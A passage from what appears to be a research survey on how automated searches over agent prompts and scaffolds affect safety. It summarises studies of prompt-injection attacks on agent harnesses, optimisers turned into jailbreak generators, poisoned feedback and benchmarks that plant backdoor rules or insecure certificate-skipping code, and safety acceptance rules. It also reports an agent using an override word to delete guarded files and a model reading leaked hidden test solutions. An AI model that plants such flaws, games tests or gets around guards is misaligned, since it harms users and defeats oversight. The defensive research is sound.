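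Some of the reversals come from differences in the scoring method. One method scores the model's written answer, and the other compares the probabilities the model assigns to fixed options. When Li and colleagues used only written answers, the highest value on TruthfulQA fell to 0.361. Reversals remained on all four benchmarks that allow written answers, so the prompt, the examples and the randomness setting, all of which a scaffold search can edit, can change the order even when the scoring method stays the same.

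The measure also counts a reversal when two models' scores differ by a single question, so it shows that the order can change but not that the difference matters. The models are small, too. When Li and colleagues ran a few configurations on larger versions of Qwen and Yi, the scores hardly varied on XSTest but still varied widely on TruthfulQA and BBQ.

### Agents that handle files and messages

The tests so far have consisted of questions and short requests, but agents also read documents, change settings and send messages. In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) built 128 sandboxed cases in which an agent doing an ordinary job encounters a malicious instruction in a file, web page or other material. They tested four models in each of three publicly available harnesses. The table shows the attack success rate averaged over three runs.

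| Model | Nanobot | Hermes | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 12.6% | 23.8% | 54.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 26.8% | 14.8% | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 37.3% | 65.4% | 54.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 55.2% | 65.6% | 80.9% |

GLM-5.2 was the safest of the four models in Nanobot, but MiniMax M3 was the safest in the other two scaffolds. Attacks on GLM had a success rate 42 percentage points higher in OpenClaw than in Nanobot, although GLM completed 95.3% of ordinary jobs in OpenClaw and 92.9% in Nanobot. A search that selected only for completed jobs would slightly favor GLM in OpenClaw, the far less safe combination. GLM also pointed out a specific security risk in 92.2% of its OpenClaw runs, so the attack often succeeded after the agent had noticed something wrong.

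Because these harnesses differ in many ways, the comparison does not show which component caused the gap. It also does not establish that Nanobot is safer in general. All four models were safer in Nanobot than in OpenClaw, but *ClawSafety* (2026) reports the opposite for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a different set of attacks, which succeeded 48.6% of the time in Nanobot and 40.0% in OpenClaw.

*V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, reports that task outcomes depended more on the harness for stronger models than for weaker ones.

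### What the type of edit can predict

Gringras concludes that developers should not assume a safety score from direct calls will hold once the model is in a scaffold, and that they should test the exact combination of model, prompt and scaffold they intend to use. The evidence is strongest for the study's four benchmarks, which measure bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals. The scaffolds were simple, and Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the tested models. Excluding Opus's results reduces the pooled loss under map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6.

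The same conclusion applies to a child agent from an automated search. Some scaffold changes left the scores almost unchanged. ReAct, for example, moved the pooled results on BBQ, TruthfulQA and sycophancy by less than a point each. Other changes caused large shifts, and the type of change was a poor predictor of which ones would. Adding a critic raised scores on one benchmark and lowered them on another. Splitting a task into sub-questions hurt most models' scores less when the sub-questions kept the answer options. Strengthening the instructions while keeping the number of calls fixed turned a small effect on BBQ into a loss of up to 22 points.

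A rule that exempts prompt edits from safety testing, or tests only edits that add new calls, would therefore miss some of the largest changes in safety scores. These experiments mostly compared whole designs, and a single edit from a search may be much smaller, so they don't show how often one edit changes a safety score. But they give developers no good reason to assume that an edit of a particular type will leave the score unchanged.

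## Experiments with harmful objectives and poisoned feedback

Most of the searches described so far had an ordinary goal, such as solving more coding tasks, and a score that nobody had falsified. In another group of experiments, researchers gave a search a harmful goal or false evidence to see what it would produce. These experiments can show that a search is able to build an unsafe agent by changing only prompts and code, not the base model. But they can't show how often this happens, because the researchers supplied the cause and often chose the conditions most likely to work.

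### Prompt optimisers with a harmful goal

In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual task score in three standard prompt optimisers (MIPROv2, GEPA and SIMBA) with a danger score. A judge model, GPT-5.1, rated each answer to a harmful question from 0 (safe) to 1 (actively dangerous). The optimisers rewrote only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request.

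The average danger score rose for all four models under all three optimisers. SIMBA had the largest effect, raising the score from 0.09 to 0.79 for Qwen3 8B, from 0.22 to 0.62 for Llama 4 Maverick, from 0.05 to 0.35 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 0.65 to 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same judge guided the search and scored the results, so part of the rise could come from wording that this judge happens to rate highly. Shamsi and colleagues checked 25 of the scores by hand and agreed with them.

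### Tampering with queries and with feedback

A developer is unlikely to choose a harmful objective, but an outsider may be able to influence the data an optimiser learns from. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared an attacker who adds harmful queries to the optimisation data with one who falsifies the feedback. They ran the TextGrad optimiser for 50 rounds, with GPT-4.1 both answering the queries and rewriting the system prompt, and measured the attack success rate on 300 held-out harmful requests.

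| Tampering | Intended score | Attack success rate at the start | Highest rate during the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries only | Helpfulness | 7% | 5% |
| Harmful queries only | Correctness | 8% | 27% |
| Harmful queries, and a harm score in place of the real feedback | Helpfulness | 7% | 54% |
| Harmful queries with invented ratings inside them | Helpfulness | 7% | 30% |
| The same, mixed with 90% mostly benign queries | Helpfulness | 8% | 18% |
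| Harmful queries with invented ratings, plus the defence | Helpfulness | 7% | 15% |

Harmful queries alone did not make the agent less safe when the score was helpfulness. After the first batch, the optimiser wrote a prompt that put safety first. The researchers suspected that this score also rewarded harmlessness, so they tried scores that separate the two. With a correctness score, the attack success rate reached 27%, although no one had tampered with the feedback. A developer can therefore make an agent less safe just by choosing a different score for the same data.

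Falsifying the feedback did far more damage. The optimiser still had instructions to maximise helpfulness, but the numbers it received measured harm. A second optimiser, Trace, reached 53%, almost the same rate as the first. This tampering is hard to notice because nobody can tell from a number alone what it measures.

An attacker without access to the feedback can write invented ratings into the queries, and the optimiser may mistake them for real ones. One defence is to mark where each query begins and ends, so that the optimiser can recognise such a rating as part of the query. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, this halved the highest attack success rate, from 30% to 15%, without lowering the helpfulness score. But 15% is twice the starting rate, and they did not test the defence against an attacker who imitates the marks. They also used only one base model. Their figures are for the worst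 of 50 rounds, so a developer who kept the final prompt might have had a safer agent.

### False reference answers

Many searches score an agent by comparing its output with reference answers, which may come from a public dataset that outsiders can edit. In *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor*, Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested false reference answers on SkillOpt, a search that rewrites a fixed model's instruction file and keeps a new version only if it scores higher on a separate validation set.

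In a question-answering experiment, researchers put a marker in 30% of the training questions and replaced the answers to those questions with a fixed phrase. In all three runs, the agent ended up with a rule to give that phrase whenever the marker appears. The agents gave the phrase for all 200 marked test questions and for none of the 200 ordinary ones. In the one run with a matched comparison, the contaminated agent answered 169 of the 200 ordinary questions correctly, and an agent developed from honest data answered 171 correctly. An accuracy test on ordinary questions would not have revealed the rule.

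The validation set in these runs was clean, but selecting versions by their score on it did not remove the rule. Koh and colleagues found that an edit with no effect on the validation score can enter the agent alongside a useful edit in the same version.

The same kind of poisoning failed on spreadsheet tasks, where none of the three runs kept the exact rule. The model that proposes edits usually generalised from the failures and left out the specific details the attack needed.

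### Benchmarks that reward a security flaw

In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a flaw when it translates source code into a runnable program. It also adds the flaw to new copies of itself, so recompiling it from clean source code doesn't remove the flaw. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) tests whether a self-modifying coding agent could pass on a flaw in a similar way. In the paper's scenario, the attacker supplies the benchmark but cannot change the agent or its base model.

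The main benchmark had five exercises in fetching data from a web address. A secure program first checks the site's certificate to confirm that it has reached the real site. In the poisoned version, a solution could pass the tests only by skipping this check. A clean version had the same exercises with valid certificates. After the search, each agent solved ten new tasks three times. These tasks used ordinary public addresses and gave no reason to skip the check.

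| System | Base model | Poisoned runs | Solutions that skipped the check, per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM with an altered prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 2 | 30 of 30 in both |
| DGM with an altered prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 0 of 30 in both |
| DGM with an altered prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 0 of 30 in both |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 2 | 30 of 30 in both |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 30 of 30 |
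| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 30 of 30 in both |

Eight runs on the clean benchmark produced no solution that skipped the check, so the poisoned benchmark caused the flaw. In every affected run, the contaminated agent was the version the search would have returned to its user.

SICA and Hyperagents wrote the flaw into their own instructions. This happened within three rounds in every SICA run with Qwen and in both Hyperagents runs. Some of the instructions covered only special cases, such as internal test servers, but the agents applied them everywhere. The flaw also appeared when fetching data was a minor part of another job, such as installing a package. Contaminated agents skipped the check in 10 to 15 out of 15 solutions to such tasks, while the original agents never skipped it.

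The DGM was affected only after Roesner and Kohno changed its diagnosis prompt. The original prompt asks for general improvements and discourages tools made for one kind of task. In early trials with that prompt, the DGM never wrote the kind of tool the attack needed. The altered prompt encouraged tools that supply ready-made code, and the DGM running on Qwen then wrote an unsafe one and used it in 59 of 60 solutions. An attacker who controls only the benchmark could not change the prompt, so the experiment does not show that the published DGM is vulnerable. Its fixed instructions seem to have protected it, although its developers wrote them to avoid overfitting rather than for security.

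Hyperagents needed no change to its prompts, but the researchers repaired an accidental leak. The task repository's history still contained the hidden tests and solutions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found them there in early runs. The DGM had the same leak. Even a benchmark from a trusted source can therefore give a search the wrong evidence.

### Where the attack failed

The base model and the scaffold both affected the outcome. In one run, gpt-oss-120b wrote an unsafe tool but never used it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted the flaw in the altered DGM but adopted it in all three runs with the other two systems.

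Other flaws were harder to plant. Roesner and Kohno began with five kinds and dropped three after preliminary tests, often because the DGM proposed a safe version of the tool. One of the remaining two was a hidden way to extract private records. It spread in one of two DGM runs on Qwen when the benchmark required the flaw, and appeared in 12 of 30 solutions. It did not spread in SICA or Hyperagents.

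They then used what they had learned from the certificate benchmark to build two more, and ran each once per system. The first led agents to accept login tokens without checking their signatures, in 43 of 48 solutions for the altered DGM, 15 for SICA and 35 for Hyperagents. The second led agents to load configuration files unsafely, in all 30 solutions for the altered DGM, 9 for SICA and 23 for Hyperagents. On the second benchmark, SICA and Hyperagents chose a less dangerous method than the DGM did.

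A single bad instruction can produce 30 faulty solutions out of 30, so that result does not show that the attack almost always works. The number of separate runs matters more. The certificate flaw took hold in 7 of 11 poisoned runs, but the researchers had selected that flaw because it looked promising.

Every task in the poisoned benchmark also pushed towards the flaw. An attacker who altered only a few tasks in a large benchmark would exert less pressure, and Roesner and Kohno leave open whether such a diluted attack would work. In the prompt-optimiser experiment by Zhao and colleagues, dilution weakened the attack but did not stop it. Koh and colleagues also tried a smaller proportion of false answers, 10 among 100 training questions. The search wrote the planted rule but did not adopt it while the validation set was clean. It did adopt the rule in three other runs, where 5% to 20% of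 the validation answers were also falsified.

### Further evolution on clean benchmarks

To test whether a clean benchmark removes the flaw, Roesner and Kohno evolved one contaminated agent from each system for four to ten more rounds. The table shows how many of 30 solutions skipped the certificate check afterwards.

| Benchmark used for further evolution | Altered DGM (Qwen) | SICA (Qwen) | Hyperagents (Sonnet) |
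|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned benchmark | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| The clean version | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| A benchmark designed to penalise this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

All three agents finished with a perfect score on the clean benchmark but still skipped the certificate check in at least 28 of 30 solutions. When a certificate is valid, a program works equally well with or without the check. Skipping it therefore doesn't lower the score, so selection doesn't favor agents that include it.

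The general security benchmark, CWEval, tests whether code is both correct and secure. The researchers added a task for this flaw, but its description did not mention HTTPS, the secure web protocol, so the task often failed to trigger the bad instruction. SICA's agent also earned a perfect score on CWEval and still skipped the check in every solution to the separate test tasks.

Only the benchmark designed with knowledge of the flaw made a clear difference. Hyperagents deleted the instruction. SICA restricted it to special cases, so the agent wrote safe code on all the test tasks even though part of the instruction remained. The DGM added a safe tool but kept the unsafe one and sometimes used it. These results come from single continuations, and more rounds might have removed more of the contamination.

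### Checking the evidence behind an agent

An inherited fault can therefore remain in an agent that later gets a clean score. Comparing that agent with a recent parent would miss the fault, as with the early edits in the audited search runs. The fault would show up in a comparison with the original agent if the test includes tasks that trigger it.

Reading the agent's prompts and code would have exposed this flaw, because the instructions to skip the check were explicit. Automated review was less reliable. SICA has a committee of three language-model reviewers, and in the Qwen runs all three endorsed skipping the check everywhere. In the Sonnet run, the model that edits the agent flagged the instruction as a security problem and proposed limiting it, but the committee recommended only simpler wording, and the instruction remained unchanged.

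Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth reviewer and told it to veto insecure changes. In the first round it approved the flaw, partly because strict checking would fail the tests. Half the solutions to the test tasks were then faulty. In the next round it objected, and all the solutions were safe. This was a single experiment, but it suggests that a reviewer should judge security without seeing how a change affects the score.

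Removing a poisoned benchmark or set of reference answers from future searches leaves its effects in the agent. Koh and colleagues eliminated the planted behaviour in one run by deleting the rule itself. Deleting a faulty edit may not be enough when later edits build on it. In runs without an attacker, Shang, Xu and colleagues recovered only 17% of the lost task performance by deleting harmful skills (*When Self-Evolution Backfires*, 2026). They attribute the limited recovery to flaws that later skills inherited. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes paired runs from clean and contaminated starting points to find out what makes such faults persist.

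A review therefore has to cover where the tasks, reference answers and scores that shaped the agent came from, including those from early rounds. This applies even when nobody intends an attack. Internal test servers often use certificates that a normal check rejects, so a company that tunes a coding agent on its own servers could accidentally reward the same shortcut.

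## Trials of rules for accepting or rejecting a change

An acceptance rule is the condition a child must meet before a search keeps it or a developer releases it. The DGM required only that a child run and still be able to edit code. Several systems from 2026 use stricter rules, and trials give some idea of which faults those rules detect.

### A rule that no task score may fall

Self-Harness has one of the simplest strict rules. In each round, the loop runs the current agent and groups its failures only when they match on all three features: what the benchmark's checker rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed to that, and what general kind of behaviour it was. The base model then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one kind of failure and accompanied by a note on what it might break.

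The loop tests every edited agent on two sets of tasks, and the proposer sees logs from only the first set. If $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the changes in the number of passes on the two sets, the loop accepts an edit only when

$$\Delta_1 \ge 0,\quad \Delta_2 \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \max(\Delta_1,\Delta_2) > 0.$$

The rule rejects an edit that gains ten passes on one set but loses one on the other. Each agent attempts every task twice, and the rule uses the total passes across both attempts. Testing a candidate on the 64 Terminal-Bench tasks therefore takes 128 runs.

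Zhang and colleagues note in *Self-Harness* that no accepted version did worse on either set. The rule guarantees this for measured scores, but chance can still let a bad edit through. The published pass rates imply that the two sets had 43 and 21 tasks. If every attempt independently had about an even chance of success, an edit with no effect would pass the rule about 28% of the time, and an edit that lowers the true pass rate by five points would pass about 10% of the time. Results on real tasks vary less between attempts than this, so the rule probably stops more of the harmful edits, but it still accepts many edits that have no effect on the true pass rate.

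When several edits pass in the same round, the loop merges them into one new agent. In the published algorithm, the merged agent becomes the next parent without having to pass the acceptance rule. The next round measures its score, but only as the baseline for new edits. If two edits work separately but fail together, the rule compares later children with an already damaged agent.

### Using the same rule for safety

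This rule checks only for task regressions. Some of these also matter for safety, because some benchmarks check an agent's side effects. AppWorld, one of the three benchmarks in the experiment, gives agents tasks in simulated phone and web applications and then inspects the state of those applications. In one task, an agent built on MiniMax M2.5 had to request money from people who had not paid. The original agent sent requests to all seven people. The edited agent read every page of the transaction history, found that four had paid, and sent requests only to the other three.

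Most benchmarks check far less than this, so a developer who wants the rule to protect safety has to add safety tests to it. If these tests form a third set and the rule only requires the child to pass at least as many of them as its parent, it can accept a child that newly refuses one rude request but newly leaks one password. Exchanging one success for another may be acceptable for coding tasks, but for safety tests somebody has to look at which cases changed.

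The safety tests that decide whether to accept an edit, and their logs, also need to stay hidden from the proposer. Otherwise the proposer may fit the agent to the particular attacks in those tests, as probably happened with the perfect security score in *Harmony Harness*. The rule also misses faults that an edited agent inherits, because it compares the agent only with its parent.

### Asking the proposer what an edit will break

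Self-Harness does not use its notes about possible damage in its acceptance rule. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that does use such predictions. GPT-5.4 was the base model, and it also proposed the changes and analyzed the logs. The agent started with a single tool for running shell commands. The search could add or change prompts, tools, control code, skills, helper agents and long-term memory, but it could not write to the benchmark's checker, the logs or the model settings.

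For each edit, the proposer records the supporting evidence, the tasks the edit should fix and the tasks it might break. In the next round, the loop runs the changed agent on all the tasks and compares the results with those predictions. If the expected fixes don't appear, the loop reverts the edit. At the end, it returns the version with the highest overall pass rate.

The pass rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0% over ten rounds on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The rounds took about 32 hours in total, with at least two attempts per task in each. Lin and colleagues then checked the proposer's predictions over nine rounds for precision (the share of predicted changes that happened) and recall (the share of actual changes that the proposer had predicted).

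| Prediction | Precision | Precision of random guesses | Recall | Recall of random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the edits would fix | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Tasks the edits would break | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

The proposer failed to predict about eight of every nine regressions. If the random guesses named as many tasks as the proposer did, the figures imply that about five tasks got worse in a typical round and that the proposer listed about five as at risk. A task it listed actually got worse only about once every two rounds.

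Lin and colleagues call the predictions of fixes reliable, but two-thirds of the predicted fixes did not happen. The comparison with random guessing also seems to overstate the proposer's advantage, because the guesses appear to be drawn from all 89 tasks, most of which already passed and had nothing to fix. If about 30 tasks were still failing at least some of the time, random guesses among them would have a precision of roughly 20%, and the proposer would be less than twice as precise as chance instead of five times. Its advantage in predicting regressions would also shrink if the guesses were limited to tasks that sometimes pass, since only those can get worse.

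Some regressions were probably chance, since an agent can solve a task twice in one round and once in the next without any edit. No proposer could predict those. But the same noise affects fixes, which the proposer predicted much better. It had read the logs of the tasks it was trying to fix but had no similar reason to study the tasks an edit might disturb.

This weakness limits the rule because the loop evaluates an edit by comparing the two prediction lists with the results. A regression that is on neither list lowers the overall score but doesn't count against any particular edit. The loop also installs each edit before testing it. That is harmless in a sandbox, but a company that changed a live agent this way would expose its users to a faulty edit before reverting it.

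Nobody has measured how well a proposer predicts safety regressions, and these results give little reason to rely on its predictions when choosing safety tests. A task that the proposer marks as risky may be worth testing further, but an empty list of risks is no evidence that an edit is safe.

### A safeguard that earned points

The same search also produced a safeguard, because the agent was failing tasks without one. In a task called path-tracing, the agent had to create an image file. It rendered the image correctly, checked it, and then deleted it while tidying up, even though the prompt already included advice against destroying verified results. In the fifth round, the search added a guard to the shell tool. Once a final check has passed, the guard records which files the check used and blocks commands that would delete them. The agent failed both attempts at the task before this edit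 and succeeded in both afterwards.

At first, the agent could override the guard by adding a special word to its command. In the seventh round, it set up a working website, then deleted the page by adding the word to two cleanup commands. Its stated reason was to leave a clean repository for grading. The search then changed the guard so that the agent could not override it for such deletions, and the agent passed that task too.

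As discussed earlier, selection is likely to remove a filter that lowers the score. Here, however, the search added a restriction on deleting files and later tightened it, because deleting the files made the agent fail. A task-based acceptance rule can therefore preserve a safeguard when the benchmark includes the accident it prevents. This restriction covers only files that a final check has used, so it would not protect a user's unrelated documents.

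A reviewer who approves the final agent because its overall score rose may also be approving parts that make it worse. Lin and colleagues tested each group of edits separately in the original agent. The new memory raised the pass rate by 5.6 points, the new tools by 3.3 and the new control code by 2.2. The new system prompt lowered it by 2.3 points, a difference of only about two tasks. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the final agent, with all the edits, gained 7.3. On the 30 hardest tasks, the agent with only the new memory scored 63.3% and the final agent 53.3%.

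### Steady averages and changed results

An average can stay the same while many individual results improve and many others worsen. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured these gains and losses on Meta's V-JEPA 2, a video world model, which is a system that learns how scenes develop over time. Each of the 506 tests shows the model two videos, one physically possible and one impossible, and the program that scores the model's output has to identify the possible one.

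Every test ran under four settings that differ in how much of the video the model uses as context. The number of correct answers across the four settings determines the test's label. Four is a consistent pass, three is a pass that depends on the setting, two is inconclusive, one is a failure that depends on the setting, and zero is a consistent failure.

The researchers revised the scoring program twice without changing the model. The first revision fixed a bug that counted empty entries in an average. The second deliberately changed how much context the program used.

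| | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before → after | 48.3% → 48.5% | 48.5% → 51.1% |
| Tests whose label changed | 11 | 214 |
| Tests that got worse | 5 | 114 |
| Tests that got better | 6 | 100 |

A rule that accepts any revision as long as accuracy does not fall would have accepted both. In the second case, the rise in accuracy is misleading because the figure leaves out inconclusive tests, and the number of those rose. Tests with a correct majority answer went from 228 out of 470 conclusive tests to 226 out of 442.

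Comparing the majority answer on each test would reveal more losses, but it would still miss 43 of the 114. In 35 of those 43, the model went from four correct answers to three. Huo and colleagues therefore recommend listing every test that passes under fewer settings than before, so that a person can inspect it. Their method needs four runs per test.

The example differs from an agent search because people wrote both revisions, which changed the scoring program rather than an agent's prompts or tools. The model also scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and small changes may flip such a model's results more easily. Huo and colleagues chose the two cases after seeing the results, so the cases don't show how often such hidden changes occur.

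A change can raise an agent's overall pass rate while lowering its pass rate on some types of problem. When Lin and colleagues tested their evolved agent on SWE-bench Verified, it passed 75.6% of all problems, compared with 75.2% for the original. Its pass rate rose from 79.2% to 81.0% on problems from the Django project but fell from 93.8% to 87.5% on those from scikit-learn. The scikit-learn drop is a difference of two problems out of 32 and may be due to chance.

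A test-by-test comparison is harder for agents because their results vary between runs. The video model gives the same answer every time under the same setting, so the revision caused every changed label. With an agent, a reviewer has to repeat any newly failed safety test on both parent and child before concluding that the edit caused the failure.

### When the search and the rule use the same tasks

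The reliability of an acceptance rule also depends on the tasks used to test changes. *Agentic Harness Engineering* used the same 89 tasks to guide the search and to report the result. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ran a version of that search with separate tasks for each purpose. It divided Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected edition of the benchmark, into 45 tasks to guide the search, 10 to choose the best version and 34 for the final test.

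| Base model | Original agent, final test | Evolved agent, final test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% |

The average gain was zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that the search overfits severely, but their figures support only a weaker claim. When they searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, the average rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%, so there was little apparent gain that could disappear on new tasks. Each task in the final test counts for almost three points, and ten tasks are too few to choose reliably among versions. The team also switched off a component that looks for useful techniques in outside sources, and used a smaller budget than the original experiment. The result shows no reliable gain from this search on new tasks, but the test could have missed a real gain of a few points.

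Another trial ran the search without access to the benchmark's tests. The proposer had to judge the agent's runs itself, and the loop had no rule for rejecting an edit, so it kept the last version. After five rounds, the average pass rate had fallen from 68.2% to 67.4%, and the rate for GPT-5.4, the strongest agent, had fallen from 75.3% to 69.7%.

Other searches have done better on held-out tasks. *Raven* (2026) describes experiments with HarnessBank, a search that accepts an edit only if there is evidence that the edited part ran and a paired comparison favours the changed agent. The first requirement can eliminate a common false success, in which the score rises by luck although the new code never ran. With the model Qwen3.6-27B, the evolved agents improved on held-out tasks from all seven benchmarks. Six of the gains met the project's own statistical criterion, but the gain on SWE-bench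 Verified, which was tested on only 26 tasks, did not.

The two findings may both be right, because a search probably helps most when the original scaffold leaves a lot to improve. Wang and colleagues suggest that strong models already solve most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that a better scaffold could help with. They found large gains on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, where agents could rewrite their scaffold separately for each game. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 that way, compared with 43.3 with the same number of actions but a fixed scaffold.

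A developer might accept a slight loss of safety for a seven-point improvement, but only if the improvement also appears on tasks other than the search tasks.

### Putting attacks into the score

The rules so far leave safety out of the score. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HARDE*, searched for scaffolds that protect an agent from attacks, and they combined safety and usefulness in one number. Each of the $N$ test cases contains an ordinary task and an attack. Let $u_i$ be 1 if the agent completes the task in case $i$, and $a_i$ be 1 if the attack succeeds. The score is

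$$\text{Safe Success} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-a_i)\,u_i,$$

the share of cases in which the agent does its job and the attack fails. After at most ten rounds, the search returns the version with the highest score.

An agent that refuses everything gets a joint score of zero, so the search can't succeed by making the agent useless. The joint score also shows how often an agent completes a task without causing harm, which separate averages can hide. On the SHADE-Arena benchmark, the unprotected agent completed 41.9% of the tasks and avoided harm in 38.7% of the cases, but did both in only 16.1%.

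The score is less suitable as a rule against regressions. Suppose a parent and child each face 100 attacked tasks:

| Outcome | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed, attack failed | 60 | 70 |
| Task not completed, attack failed | 30 | 5 |
| Attack succeeded | 10 | 25 |

The child's Safe Success is 70% and the parent's is 60%, so the search would choose the child, although attacks on it succeed two and a half times as often. The child scores higher because it completes tasks that the parent abandoned, and failing a task safely doesn't count toward the score. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues would need a separate limit on successful attacks as well as the joint score. Every case also includes an attack, so the score doesn't measure how often the agent blocks a harmless action when nobody is attacking it.

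*EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combined usefulness and safety differently, subtracting the attack success rate from the percentage of ordinary tasks completed. This score also allows a gain in usefulness to offset a loss of safety. A version that completes ten more tasks in a hundred scores higher even if five more attacks in a hundred succeed. However, the designer model receives separate results for ordinary tasks, harmful user requests and planted instructions, so it can identify which got worse.

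The search produced one scaffold for each of 15 combinations of base model and type of work. On held-out tasks, the average success rate of harmful requests fell from 50.9% to 12.6%, and that of planted instructions fell from 40.4% to 7.4%. Average completion of ordinary tasks fell from 83.1% to 79.8%, but the change varied widely. Qwen3.7-plus lost 16.7 points on file-system work, while Kimi-K2.5 gained 23.3 points on financial work.

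Even a score that includes attacks can lead a search to delete a safeguard. For Kimi-K2.5 in a telecommunications setting, the search removed a general safety instruction that lowered usefulness by ten points and stopped no attacks that other checks missed. The held-out results were good, so the deletion may have been right. But the score covered only the attacks in the search's tests, so it would not have shown a loss of protection against other attacks.

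### A critic that cannot see the results

*EvoSafeHarness* adds a check before scoring. A second model, the critic, reads each proposed scaffold in a fresh context. It receives a description of the setting and its security requirements, but not the test tasks, earlier results or the designer's reasoning. For each protective rule, the critic looks for the easiest way around it, such as renaming a file, rewording an instruction or using a different tool for the same action. If a rule depends on a particular name or phrase, the designer must repair it before testing.

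A candidate that gets past the critic goes through four stages:

1. The program checks that the scaffold loads and has not changed any protected part.
2. The agent attempts a few ordinary and adversarial tasks, three in the main experiment.
3. The agent continues to 12 tasks. The search stops only if the upper end of a 95% confidence bound puts the candidate more than 10 points below an agent with no defence.
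4. The remaining candidates complete all 30 search tasks, and the best score wins.

The third stage saves money but does little to ensure safety. With 12 tasks the confidence bound is wide, so a candidate that looks clearly worse than the undefended agent may still continue. The staged procedure cut the cost of evaluating 93 candidates from $183 to $104. In all 22 searches that Li and colleagues replayed, it led to the same final choice as the more expensive schedule.

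Three searches were repeated without the critic to test its effect. Every run used Kimi-K2.5 as the base model. The score is task completion minus attack success.

| Type of work | Search score, with critic | Search score, no critic | Held-out score, with critic | Held-out score, no critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65 | 65 | 69.0 | 50.5 |
| Telecommunications | 85 | 95 | 85.2 | 76.2 |
| File system | 35 | 45 | 81.4 | 50.5 |

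The searches without a critic did as well or better on the tasks available during the search, but worse on new ones. In telecommunications, one of the rules protected personal data only when the agent called one of two named tools, so it would not have covered any other tool with the same access. The cause is less clear in finance, where a later audit found no rules of this kind in either scaffold. Each row compares one search with one other, so part of each gap may be due to chance.

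In the file-system search, the designer noticed without any critic that one of its protections depended on file names, and it built two later versions with a better protection. The search still returned the earlier, fragile version because the scores were tied and the tie-break favoured the version that used fewer resources. The acceptance rule did not take the designer's finding into account. The critic can act on such a finding because it can send a scaffold back regardless of the scaffold's score.

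This critic has a narrower task than the model auditors that read code changes from completed searches. It looks for protections that are easy to evade, so it may miss an edit that makes an agent less cautious without changing any protection. Withholding the results from the critic is still a sensible precaution, as Roesner and Kohno's experiment with an added reviewer suggested.

### The faults each rule has faced

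The trials used quite different faults, which limits what each one says about safety regressions.

| Rule | Condition for accepting a version | Faults in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Harness | No fewer passes on either task set, and more on at least one | Task failures during a real search |
| *Agentic Harness Engineering* | The predicted fixes appear; the best total wins | Task failures during a real search |
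| HarnessBank | The edit ran, and a paired comparison favours it | Task failures during a real search |
| Test-by-test comparison, by Huo and colleagues | A person inspects every test that got worse | Two revisions to a scoring program for a video model |
| HARDE | Highest share of tasks completed with the attack defeated | Attacks from safety benchmarks |
| EvoSafeHarness | The critic finds no easy evasion; the best balance of usefulness and safety wins | Attacks from safety benchmarks |

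None of these trials tested whether a rule stops the safety regressions that an ordinary search for task performance can cause. The first three rules judged real edits from such searches, but only by their effect on tasks. HARDE and EvoSafeHarness measured safety, and EvoSafeHarness's held-out results are good evidence that a search can make agents safer when its score includes attacks. But both searches had safety as a goal from the start, so their designers were looking for better defences rather than accidental losses of safety.

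The closest evidence comes from the *Harmony Harness* experiments on secure code, in which Yu and colleagues searched for better functionality and measured security before and after the search. They did not compare how much safety loss different acceptance rules prevented. Researchers could test this by running the same search several times on harmless tasks, with a safety rule in half the runs, and then giving the final agents a safety test that neither the search nor the rule had used.

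## The statistics of testing after every change

A search with a safety rule must accept or reject each edited agent based on a limited number of test cases. Unsafe acts may be rare, an agent may behave differently when it repeats a case, and a long search gives bad edits many chances to pass by luck. The number of tests a developer needs depends on these factors and on the claim the tests have to support.

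### What a clean result shows

If an agent acts unsafely in a share $p$ of cases, it passes $n$ independent tests without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. An agent with a rate of 1% would pass 100 tests about 37% of the time, so a clean result on 100 tests says little about rates that low. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a developer needs so many tests that an agent at 1% would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

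$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1.$$

That means 299 tests without a failure. For a rate below 1 in 10,000, the same calculation gives 29,956.

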